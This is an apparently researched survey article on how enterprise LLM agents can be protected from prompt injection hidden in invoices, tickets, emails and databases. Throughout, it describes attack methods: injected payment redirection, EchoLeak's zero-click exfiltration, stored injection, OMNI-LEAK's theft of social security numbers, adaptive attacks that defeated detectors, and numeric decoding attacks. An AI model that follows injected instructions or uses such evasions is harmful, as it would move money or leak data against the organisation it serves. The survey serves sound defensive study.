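# Architectures for safe use of untrusted external data by enterprise LLM agents

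## Why is outside data dangerous to an enterprise agent?

An enterprise LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to do office work in a company's own software. The model works through a task by choosing which tools to call, one after another. Tools are functions that do things such as query a database, send an email or make a payment. Much of this work starts from text that outsiders wrote, such as suppliers' invoices, customers' support tickets and web pages, which anyone can publish. Data is untrusted if someone outside the organisation's control could have written or altered it.

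An outsider can hide instructions in outside data, and a model that reads them may follow them using the company's permissions. This attack is called prompt injection. No current model reliably resists it, so security engineers design architectures that arrange databases, tools, data formats and separate models so that a model that follows injected instructions can do little harm.

### How an agent works

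On each call, a language model reads its context and produces text. The context contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and everything the program has added since. Developers turn the model into an agent by wrapping it in a loop, which *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks into six steps. The program collects the system prompt and the user's request. It may then fetch related documents from a knowledge store. The model may write out some reasoning, and then it names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary code runs the tool. The program adds the result to the context, and the next round begins.

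A finance clerk might ask an accounts-payable agent to process the invoices that arrived this week. The agent has three tools: one opens an invoice from the mailbox suppliers use, one looks up a supplier's bank account and payment terms in the company's database, and one schedules a payment for a given amount, account, and date. For an ordinary invoice, the agent uses the tools in that order. To schedule the payment, the model only writes a line of text that names the payment tool, and the surrounding program acts on that line.

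### Instructions and data in one stream

By the time the model writes the payment call, its context contains the developer's instructions, the clerk's request, the supplier's record and the full text of the invoice. A conventional program has separate inputs for different kinds of data. An agent, as Wang and colleagues describe it, keeps everything in a single context with textual markers between the parts, and the model processes it all as one sequence. The markers suggest who wrote each part, but they are only text, and nothing in this design prevents a sentence in the invoice from influencing the next tool call the way a sentence from the clerk would.

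Databases once had the same problem. Web programs used to build commands in SQL, the standard database language, by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a half-written query. A visitor to a supplier search page could type a name followed by a fragment of SQL, and the database would run the fragment as part of the command. Parameterised queries solved this problem after better recognition of malicious input had failed to. The program sends the command first, with blanks in it, and the database fixes the command's structure before putting the visitor's text into the blanks, so the text is treated only as a value, whatever it contains. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting, and concludes that the problems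 solved in this family were solved by structural changes rather than detection.

The defense against SQL injection does not carry over to language models, because it relies on SQL's grammar, which lets a parser tell a command from a value by its position. In natural language, the sentence "please use our new bank account" may be an order, a quotation or a plain fact, depending on who wrote it and to whom, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they occur. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which current models did not separate instructions from data well enough to rely on, and neither prompting nor fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) reliably fixed this.

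Agents also pose a problem that SQL programmers never faced, because the clerk wants the invoice to influence the payment. The amount and due date come from the invoice, so an agent that ignored it would be safe but useless.

### Prompt injection and the threat model

Direct prompt injection arrives in the user's own message, as when a customer tries to talk a shop's chatbot into a discount. Indirect prompt injection arrives in content that the agent takes in while it works, such as an email, a web page, a file or the result of a tool call. The indirect form is the main worry in an enterprise, where the user is usually an employee who has no wish to attack the company. The two forms can overlap. A clerk who pastes a supplier's email into a request puts an outsider's text in the part of the context that most designs trust. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*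 (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) drops the distinction and uses one name for both.

Claims about a defence mean little without a threat model, a description of what the attacker can do and what the defender wants to protect. Narisetty and colleagues set out the threat model that has become standard for agents. The attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system works, including any defence in place, and can adjust and try again after each failure. The attacker cannot alter the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know how a system works, and they consider a defence weak if it works only while it stays secret.

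A company needs to protect the integrity of consequential actions, so that payments, messages and changes to records happen only as it intends, and the confidentiality of whatever data the agent can reach. Attackers may also target availability by trying to stop the agent from working, though researchers have studied this less. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 30 covered attacks on integrity, four on confidentiality and two on availability.

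An attacker could send the company an ordinary-looking invoice containing a passage written for the accounts-payable agent. The passage presents paying a different bank account, or making an extra payment, as a routine step in handling the document. When the agent opens the invoice, the passage enters its context. If the model treats the passage as part of its task, the next tool call sends money to the attacker. The bank receives a valid request from an authorised system, and the clerk receives a report that the invoices are paid. The same tool can also leak confidential information, since a payment usually carries a reference line that the payee can read, and a misled model could write another supplier's prices there.

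A forged invoice for goods that nobody ordered contains false data but no instructions. It can deceive human clerks as well as agents, and defences against prompt injection do not automatically catch it.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack of this kind, named EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. An attacker with no account at the target company could carry it out by emailing one of its employees. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the steps in *EchoLeak*. The email's instructions read like normal business prose addressed to a person. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its retrieval step could pull the email into the context alongside internal material. Copilot's answer then contained a reference that made the employee's software send internal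 data to the attacker's server as soon as it displayed the answer, without anyone clicking on anything.

The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved web domains. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and documents that Copilot had fetched. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and said no customers were affected. The public vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw critical, at 9.3.

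EchoLeak was demonstrated against a live product and has no known victims. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection that caused concrete data theft in a production system. But the programmer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, called it an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. The attack is troubling for designers because it worked even though Copilot could not send email. The data left when Copilot displayed an answer, which few people would have thought to list among the assistant's tools.

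### AgentDojo, the usual test

Researchers need repeatable attacks to compare defences. Most results on agent architectures come from experiments in AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office suite with email and calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and an online bank. The agent's tools change the state of the simulation, so a payment moves money between simulated accounts.

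The original version has 97 user tasks, which are requests an honest user might make, and 27 injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. It pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite, which gives 240 cases in the office suite, 105 in Slack, 140 in travel and 144 in banking, or 629 in all. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. The banking suite resembles the accounts-payable agent's work. In one user task the agent has to pay a bill it finds in a text file, and in one injection task the attacker wants as much money as possible sent to another account. The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have written it, in places the agent has to read to do its job.

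Ordinary code does the scoring, by inspecting the state of the simulation after each run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model as judge because a successful injection might mislead the judge as well. They report three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent still completes the user's task, with no harmful side effects.
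- The targeted attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

In 2024, the models solved less than 66% of the tasks without any attack. Attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases, and a separate detector reduced the attack success rate to 8%. Those models are long out of date, but the scoring is still used.

AgentDojo has two weaknesses that affect how later results should be read. Its standard attack is a generic message that isn't adapted to the defence being tested. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add stronger attacks, but many teams have reported results on only the supplied ones. Wang and colleagues also criticise the tasks, because in most existing benchmarks the user's request fully specifies the job, whereas real agents often have to decide what to do from what they find. A defence that cuts the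 agent off from outside content may therefore prevent it from doing much of its work in an office, even though it can still complete nearly as many tasks on such a benchmark.

### Why training and filtering do not settle it

The obvious remedies are a better model or a filter in front of it, and both looked promising on fixed sets of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

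One method was an automated search in which a language model proposed variants of the malicious text, a program tried them on the defended system and scored the results, and the best variants became the starting point for the next round. Another used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model on those scores. The group also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand. Ten of the twelve defences dealt with prompt injection, and the automated attacks had these results against them:

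| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Delimiters set trusted text apart from data | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The program repeats the user's request after the untrusted data | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning on example attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Fine-tuning on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% for each |
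| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | A model must repeat a secret key despite the data; failure signals an injection | Every case tested |
| MELON | A second run with a dummy request; repeated tool calls signal an injection | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The remaining two defences were against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content out of the model, and attacks on them succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each one on the benchmark its own designers had used. The attacks on detectors also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which an outsider who mails in invoices would not normally see. But the human participants had only limited feedback, and together they succeeded in every case in a shared subset,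 compared with 69% for the automated search.

Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, stress the user's task, so the attacks that succeeded against them presented the malicious step as something the task required. Fine-tuning taught models to resist the attacks in the training set, but new ones got through. Detection was perhaps the hardest, because many of the texts that got past the detectors looked like office notes about a company procedure. A detector strict enough to stop those would also stop a good deal of honest correspondence, such as a supplier's notice that it has changed banks.

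Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer among several, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. They object to treating a low success rate for known attacks as evidence about unknown ones. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search reached 96% in the same environment.

### How current models do

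Many of these defences wrapped or retrained models that were modest even in 2025. The strongest models have since improved, but attacks still sometimes succeed against them. In 2026 the security company Gray Swan, with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes, published the results of a public contest to attack 13 models of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 generation. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

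In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it, which made success harder. But the attackers also had advantages, since they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on the success of single-turn attacks, not a forecast of how often real attacks work.

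The success rate for a single attempt also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for an automated adaptive attacker against the same Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time within one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured 63.0% suggests that some situations are much harder to exploit than others. That rate is still too high for a payment system, because sending a hundred invoices costs almost nothing.

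An agent's vulnerability depends as much on its setting as on its model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

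Later models resist direct injection much better than indirect injection, which is the kind an enterprise agent is exposed to when it reads invoices. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the German IT company ctsd, reports that OpenAI's model of September 2026 had 99.99% resistance to direct injections but an 8.5% failure rate when the attack came through documents, emails or web pages. The indirect failure rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was 4.8%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model.

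The test closest to ordinary office work is *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026). It ran 19 models three times each on 41 tasks in a simulated company with ten business systems, including Salesforce, Zendesk and Slack. Some of the company's records contained misleading text planted for the test. Every model followed planted text at least once, and this happened in 266 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer (12%). Many tasks had no planted text aimed at them, and the rate was much higher on some that did. Slack messages that falsely described a solved support ticket as reopened misled 16 of the 19 models, in 47 of 57 runs. Claude Opus 5.5 was not misled, and in one run it checked the ticket's history and noted that the history showed no reopening.

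Many of the planted texts contained a false claim but no command, so the benchmark measures whether agents believe false information as well as whether they are vulnerable to prompt injection. Most tasks' instructions also didn't mention planted text, which a company's instructions could do. But the wording of the planted texts was fixed in advance, and nobody tuned it against any particular model.

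Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI's view that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend assuming that the model will sometimes fail and designing the system around that. Their rule is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. The accounts-payable agent may therefore take the payee's name from the invoice, but it must get the payee's bank account from a source that the invoice's sender cannot edit. Few researchers have yet tested such systems against adaptive attacks of the kind that broke the filters.

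## When can a database be trusted?

The accounts-payable agent can safely take a supplier's bank account details from the company's database only if the sender of an invoice cannot change that entry. Trust depends on who can write to the database, since an outsider may have written data that sits on the company's own servers. A trusted database is one where the company controls who can write to it and by what routes, so that its contents may inform consequential actions such as payments.

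Trust in a database has to be decided field by field. Suppose that only finance staff can edit the supplier table. They may make mistakes, and a dishonest employee could plant a false entry, but an outsider would first have to break into an employee's account. The support system's ticket table may sit on the same server behind the same password, yet its description column holds whatever customers typed into a web form, so an agent that reads it is reading untrusted text. Other columns in the same row are safer, because software assigns the ticket number and support staff set the status. If a self-service portal let suppliers edit their own contact names, that column of the supplier table would also contain outside text, even if only staff could edit the bank account column.

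Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a furniture retailer's chatbot that looks up answers in company documents. They consider injection unlikely as long as the lookup leaves out product reviews. If an employee planted an attack, the company could presumably identify them, which is rarely possible with an anonymous reviewer. They would still run an injection detector over a knowledge base too large to check by hand.

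A quicker method is to sort tools instead of fields, since an agent has far fewer tools than its databases have columns. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026), which describes a defence that monitors an agent's tool calls, divides retrieval tools into trusted ones, which return data controlled by the company's own system, and untrusted ones, which return data that outsiders can influence. In an email program, it classes the tools that fetch contacts and drafts as trusted and those that read emails and attachments as untrusted. But trusting a whole tool is safe only if every field it returns has a trusted writer. A draft reply often quotes the message it answers, and some mail programs fill the contact list with names that senders chose for themselves.

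### Stored injection

Malicious text in a support ticket usually has no effect until an agent reads the database row, perhaps months later and on behalf of an employee who never saw the ticket. This attack is called stored prompt injection. The web form accepts the text, and protections against SQL injection let it through because they are designed to store any text faithfully as a value.

*Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, traces an attack on a test agent that answers questions from a database. A customer enters malicious text in a field for feedback or delivery instructions. Later, a customer service representative asks about that customer's purchases. The model turns the question into SQL, and the database returns rows that include the text. The program pastes the rows into a second prompt, telling the model to summarise them.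 Instead, the model writes a phishing email that looks like a notice from the IT department, and the service's email function sends it to staff.

Search indexes have the same weakness. Many agents look up documents in a vector store, an index that finds text by similarity of meaning. Park describes an attacker who submits an entry with a title close to what users are likely to ask about. Once the service indexes the entry, a similar question from any user may bring the attacker's text into the model's context.

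Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, compare the attack to stored cross-site scripting, in which a visitor leaves a script on a website and it runs in the browsers of later readers. They divide it into four stages:

- Injection: the malicious text enters through a normal interface.
- Persistence: some form of it survives in memory, files or application records.
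- Incorporation: a later session loads it into the model's context.
- Activation: it changes what the agent says or does.

The researchers built 486 test cases in simulated shopping, travel and finance settings to measure each stage. In each test, the agent first handled a malicious request and could save content from it. The researchers then ended the session, deleted the conversation but kept the stored data, and sent a harmless request in a new session. On average across five models, the agent saved the malicious content in 77.4% of cases. It loaded 86.3% of what it had saved, and 64.6% of what it loaded changed its behaviour as the attacker wanted. Overall, 41.9% of the attacks succeeded. Planting a false fact worked more often (73.6%) than changing the agent's actions (35.5%).

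The agent itself wrote the bad records in these tests, and the records did not have to match the attacker's wording. Anything an agent writes after reading untrusted text is therefore also untrusted. For example, if a model summarises a customer's complaint and saves the summary in an internal notes column, the summary looks like staff data but still depends on what the customer wrote.

Access rights do not prevent stored injection either. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built a company assistant in which a coordinating agent passes questions to an SQL agent and can ask another agent to send emails. Employee data was split between a public table and a private one, which held social security numbers and was open only to privileged users. The attacker, who lacked that privilege, put instructions in the public table's department-name field. When a privileged user asked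 an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in, the SQL agent read the instructions while it had that user's rights. It then fetched the numbers and got the coordinator to have them emailed to the attacker. Of five models from 2025, each tested in 3,000 runs, only Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every version of the attack. Naik and colleagues do not specify how the text gets into the table, but they suggest it could arrive, for example, in a customer complaint that the company's software files automatically.

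### Making a trusted record from outside data

A company has to record what its suppliers bill, so it cannot keep all outside data out of its databases. But it can control the path that data takes to get in. For an invoice, that path could have five parts.

The first is an authenticated source. The supplier logs in to a portal or signs the file, so the company knows who sent it. The data also has to be protected from tampering after that. In the healthcare system that *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) describes, the application server assembles each prompt from stored records, and users can change those records only through the application's normal access controls. This stops attackers from altering a prompt in transit across the network, but users can still write in the clinical fields, so that text needs its own safeguards.

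A database entry can have a verified author and still be false, but a language model can easily treat proof of authorship as evidence that the entry is true. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had agents choose between software packages using descriptions written by the packages' publishers. One description falsely stated that the competing package was no longer being developed. It contained no instructions and came from a genuine account. The undefended agent picked the package with the false description in all 72 cases. When the entry carried a valid signature, the agent still did so in 69, and half of its replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim.

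Louck and colleagues propose checking an author's "standing", meaning whether the author is entitled to make claims about a given subject. Software can look up who owns a package without finding out whether the package is really abandoned. When they used this check to decide which entries needed treatment, it stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. A company could apply the same rule to suppliers, letting each state its own delivery dates but make no claims about other suppliers. The check does not catch a publisher's lies about its own product.

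The step after authentication is typed extraction, in which a parser, or a model that has no tools, takes only the supplier number, order number, amount and due date from the invoice. A field that accepts only a number cannot hold a sentence of instructions.

Ordinary code then checks the values against existing records. The supplier must exist, the order must be open, and the amount must not exceed what the company ordered. The forged invoice for goods nobody ordered fails these checks.

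Some genuine values cannot pass such checks. For example, a supplier that changes banks has to send an account number that doesn't match the one on file. An employee can call the supplier at the phone number already in the database and approve the change if the supplier confirms it. This is endorsement, an explicit decision by a person or a check to treat untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. The decision applies only to that purpose, so approving an account number for payments does not make the supplier's covering letter safe for the agent to read.

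Finally, the database should record where each value came from, what extracted it and who endorsed it (its provenance). *MemLineage* (2026) describes an agent memory that does something similar for whole entries by signing each one with its writer's key, where the writer may be the user, the agent or another tool. Business records need provenance for each field because one row often has several writers. If the company learns that an attacker has controlled a supplier's account since March, it can then find every value that came through that account.

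For the two example tables, the result could look like this:

| Field | Who can determine its content | What the agent may do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank account | Finance staff, after a call to the supplier | Pay into it |
| Invoice amount | The supplier, up to the value of an open order | Pay that amount |
| Ticket status | Support staff | Choose the next step |
| Ticket description | Any customer | Pass it to a person, or to a model that cannot act |
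| Model's summary of the ticket | In effect, the customer | The same as the description |

### An agent that writes its own queries

Many companies want an agent that can answer any question about their data, including data that never went through such a process. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine this case using an SQL agent. An employee might ask whether product A or product B has the better sales outlook. The model writes an SQL query, reads the result, writes Python code to analyse or chart it, and repeats these steps until the answer seems good enough. An attacker may control the question or some of the database's contents.

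In the simplest design, the agent has full access to the database and can run any Python code. This is most useful to people who cannot program, because the agent can look at a poor result and try another approach. But malicious text in a single row can lead the model to steal or alter data, waste computing power or run the attacker's code.

A safer design keeps query results away from the model. The model writes the query and the analysis code, and the code processes whatever the database returns. If a product's name contains an injected instruction, the code counts it or prints it on a chart like any other name. The agent can still answer a question that takes one query and a chart, but it cannot notice that half the sales figures are missing and write a better query. If the developers let the model read the results to judge whether the answer is sufficient, injected instructions can reach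 it again. Even without that change, an attacker can still mislead the model through the user's question.

Developers can also run the Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. This stops malicious code from changing production systems or sending data to an outside server, without making the agent less useful. Data can still leak through the analysis, for instance in a chart that shows more than the user should see. SQL queries need less isolation, because SQL can do less than Python and databases have their own access controls. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider asking the user to approve every transfer of data, but find it impractical because each query and each repetition adds more requests.

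A sandbox limits what bad code can do, and hiding the results keeps the database's contents from shaping the code, so there is good reason to use both. But hiding the results is crude, because it treats a supplier's name entered by finance staff as strictly as a customer's complaint.

### Data Flow Control

Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, object that the published design patterns restrict agents to fixed database queries, so developers have to predict all the data that future tasks will need. This is a fair criticism of an agent that only fills in query templates. It applies less to the SQL agent, which writes its own queries but gives up reading the results. Summers and colleagues propose Data Flow Control, in which the agent can write any query and the database checks where each row of the answer came from.

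Access control decides whether a user may read a table or a row. A data-flow policy also governs how rows are combined. For example, an analyst may be allowed to read the expenses table, while a privacy policy allows reports to contain only totals that cover at least two people. Whether a query complies depends on which rows contributed to each total, so checking the analyst's permission to read the table is not enough.

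The simplest policy against prompt injection adds a column called "sanitized" to every table. Its value is false by default for anything users or agents write and becomes true when a person or a check approves the row. The database then removes from query results any row that depends on an unsanitized row. Summers and colleagues give the example of a merchant's description of matcha tea that contains an instruction to delete the users table. Under this policy, an agent that asks for product descriptions never receives that description.

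To enforce such rules, the database needs a precise definition of provenance. Suppose a query joins one supplier, *a*, with two of its invoices, *b*₁ and *b*₂, and adds up the amounts. Database researchers write the provenance of the total as *a*·*b*₁ + *a*·*b*₂, where multiplication means the query combined two rows and addition means several combinations contributed. But a database may rearrange a query before running it to save time. If it adds up the invoices before the join, the provenance becomes *a*·(*b*₁ + *b*₂). The total is the same, but a policy that counted the row symbols would find four in the first expression and three in the second.

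Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, solve this by multiplying out the brackets and applying the policy to the resulting list of products, which is the same however the database runs the query. If *M*(*o*) is the list for an output row *o*, and *B* is the policy's condition, the database returns *o* when *B*(*M*(*o*)) is true. Otherwise it removes the row, replaces it or cancels the query, depending on the policy. In this policy language, a rule for the accounts-payable agent could look like this:

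```
SOURCE REQUIRED Suppliers
SINK Payments
CONSTRAINT Suppliers.id = Payments.supplier_id
  AND Suppliers.bank_account = Payments.account
ON FAIL KILL
```

The rule applies to everything the agent writes to the payments table. The database cancels the command unless each new payment derives from a row in the supplier table with the same supplier number and bank account. If the agent copied an account number from an invoice, the database would cancel the command even if the number was correct, because the payment would not derive from a supplier row.

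Recording full provenance can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Summers and Wu avoid this by rewriting each query so that it evaluates the policy's condition as it runs. With one simple policy on a standard set of business queries, the average overhead was about zero on five database engines, including PostgreSQL and SQL Server. In a more detailed test on the DuckDB engine, the overhead stayed below 10% for every query except one, which tests whether matching rows exist and needs a rewrite that takes more computation.

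Language models are a poor substitute for such checks. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 whether queries broke simple policies, such as a limit on an average quantity. The models reached an F1 score of only 0.4, where 1 means no missed violations and no false alarms. They saw only the first 100 rows of each result, which made the task harder. Summers and Wu gave GPT-5.2 an easier task, checking 1,000 status changes against a short list of permitted ones. It made no mistakes but took about a hundred times as long as the database.

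The guarantee covers one query at a time, and only queries without features such as negation and recursion. Ang and colleagues give an example of a leak it does not prevent, in which an agent asks for a department's total travel expenses and then for the same total without one employee. Both queries comply with a rule that allows only totals, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals what that employee spent.

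*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath et al., 2026) extends the method from database queries to an agent's tool calls. It represents each tool as two tables, one for inputs and one for outputs. A tool call is then an attempt to add a row to an input table, and a policy can require, for example, that a product in the shopping cart come from the user's order history. If a call violates a policy, the system tells the agent which policy it violated and where the values may come from. The agent must then write a query that takes the values from a permitted source.

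They tested this on AgentDyn, a harder successor to AgentDojo. With the open model Qwen3 235B, the agent completed 61% of its tasks and no attack succeeded. Ending the run at the first violation lowered task completion by 36.2% compared with no defence, while giving the agent specific feedback instead raised it by 6.5%.

The zero attack rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test used one standard attack message that nobody adapted to the defence. In some AgentDyn tasks, the information the agent needs and the injected instructions are also in the same document. Provenance records cannot separate them, so the policies call a language model to judge whether the text contains instructions. This model is a detector, like those that adaptive attacks defeated in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The "sanitized" column has a similar problem. An agent that should summarise customer complaints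 receives nothing until a person or program approves them, and if a pattern-matching program approves them, any injected instructions that its patterns miss will reach the agent.

### Authorisation outside the model

A company also has to control which data each user may see through the agent. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (Ahmed, 2026) proposes an architecture where ordinary code makes these decisions for agents that query business databases. If developers instead put a rule in the prompt, such as "show managers only their own region", a misled model can ignore it. Ahmed points out that if the model decides what users may see, any change to the prompt could also open a security hole.

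Take a user who asks which customers with overdue invoices also have unresolved support cases. The agent would handle the question in stages:

1. A model works out what the user wants and which areas of data it involves, here finance and support.
2. A policy service looks up which areas, customers and fields the user's role permits.
3. The agent matches any customers in the question to their identification numbers. If a name is ambiguous, it asks the user to choose, but only among customers the user may know about.
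4. A planner selects tables and valid ways to join them from a registry, which administrators have to keep up to date.
5. A check confirms that these tables can answer the question. If they cannot, the agent asks for clarification or stops.
6. An approved service runs the query and applies the permissions again, so that nothing the model wrote can widen the user's access.
7. The agent explains the answer and records its sources, filters and policy decisions.

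The explanation needs care too. A reply such as "I was unable to retrieve ticketing data" tells the user that such data exists.

Ahmed tested the design on invented data, with 21 questions, four user roles and two data sources. A simple agent translated each question into a query and ran it. The staged agent also checked permissions, matched names, validated tables and joins, and could decline to answer. It handled 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 43% for the simple agent. The simple agent broke the access policy seven times and gave eight confident wrong answers, while the staged agent did neither. When both agents chose to answer, both were 90% accurate, so the improvement came from declining the right questions.

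This result is close to what the design guarantees. The simple agent had no permission check and refused nothing, so it was bound to fail on every forbidden question. Both agents also received the same ready-made interpretation of each question, and their average response times were under half a millisecond, far too short for a call to a large language model. The test therefore measured the code around the model and excluded the model's mistakes. It also included no prompt injection.

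Permission checks can also fail to prevent theft even when they are coded correctly. In the attack by Naik and colleagues, the SQL agent was working for someone entitled to see the social security numbers, so a correct check would have approved the query. To stop the theft, the company would have needed a rule about where the numbers could go, such as a ban on emailing them to outside addresses.

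## What can a predefined schema keep out?

Typed extraction, which reduces an invoice to a few values before they enter a database, can also protect an agent while it works. One model reads the invoice and fills in a form. A second model, which can schedule payments, receives only the form. If no field on the form can hold a sentence, an attacker's instructions in the invoice never reach the second model.

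The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no consequential tools. The privileged model plans the work and calls those tools, but never reads untrusted text. The handoff is the completed form that passes between them. Its schema is a fixed list of fields, each with a type and permitted values.

### Four types that cannot hold an instruction

Earlier designs with two models let nothing readable cross from one to the other. The privileged model could pass on the quarantined model's results as opaque variables, which are named values it cannot read, but it could not base a decision on them. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, relax this rule. Their method lets the quarantined model return values of four types:

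- An integer has only digits and perhaps a minus sign, and an instruction needs words.
- A floating-point number, which can have a decimal part, is just as strictly numeric.
- A Boolean is either true or false, so it does no more than the numbers 0 and 1 would.
- A value from a fixed list (an enum) may contain words, but the developer wrote and vetted them in advance. The attacker can influence which entry the model picks but cannot add one.

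A handoff can combine several such values or include lists of them, but a long list of numbers can spell out text. In the standard character code, 112, 97, 121 stands for "pay", and a capable model might decode a few hundred such numbers into a paragraph. Jacob and colleagues therefore cap the length of lists to prevent what they call decoding attacks. Their definition admits any integer, but single integers need a cap too, because a 300-digit number can encode about 125 characters of text.

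An enum is safe only if outsiders had no part in writing its list of allowed values. Suppliers choose their own company names, so a list of supplier numbers is safer than a list of supplier names.

### Enforcing the schema

The schema has to hold even when an attacker completely controls the quarantined model, so asking that model for the right format is not enough. Model providers offer a feature called structured outputs that enforces the schema. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step the provider's software blocks the tokens that would break the schema. A misled model can still write the wrong number in a number field, but it cannot write a word there.

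The feature has gaps that matter for security. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company's service enforces types but not numerical ranges or maximum list lengths, the limits that prevent decoding attacks. It may also return an enum value with different capitalisation from the schema's. OpenAI's service enforces both limits, except on fine-tuned models, according to its own *Structured outputs*.

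With either provider, a reply can fall outside the schema if the model refuses the request for safety reasons or reaches its length limit. A refusal is free text, and an attacker could try to provoke one with an alarming invoice. The company's own code should therefore check every handoff again and discard any that fails, without showing it to the privileged model.

OpenAI also warns that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, so an invoice schema, for example, needs a way to record that the document is not an invoice.

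### Three agents with typed handoffs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents that have to make decisions based on outsiders' text, each with and without the defence:

| Agent and model | Contents of the handoff | Utility, undefended → defended | Attack success, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | Two scores per review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar, GPT-4o | Suggested time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
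| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Bug type, size of the fix, places in the code | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping agent looks for a product matching a user's request in a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. The attacker adds a message to one review of the right product, claiming that the product is a banned substance and telling the agent to leave the page. In the defended version, the quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged agent uses the median of each score and the number of reviews. It still reads the rest of the page, including the product description, so the result covers only attacks in reviews. On a marketplace where anyone can sell, the description would also need to go through the quarantined model.

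The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who may be hostile. The attacker answers each of the agent's emails by asking for the user's events that week and their descriptions. The undefended agent sent private details in 63 of 100 email threads. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns the thread into a list of times the other person suggested, chosen from a fixed set of slots. The privileged agent compares these times with the user's calendar, then either books the meeting or has a separate model write an email proposing other times.

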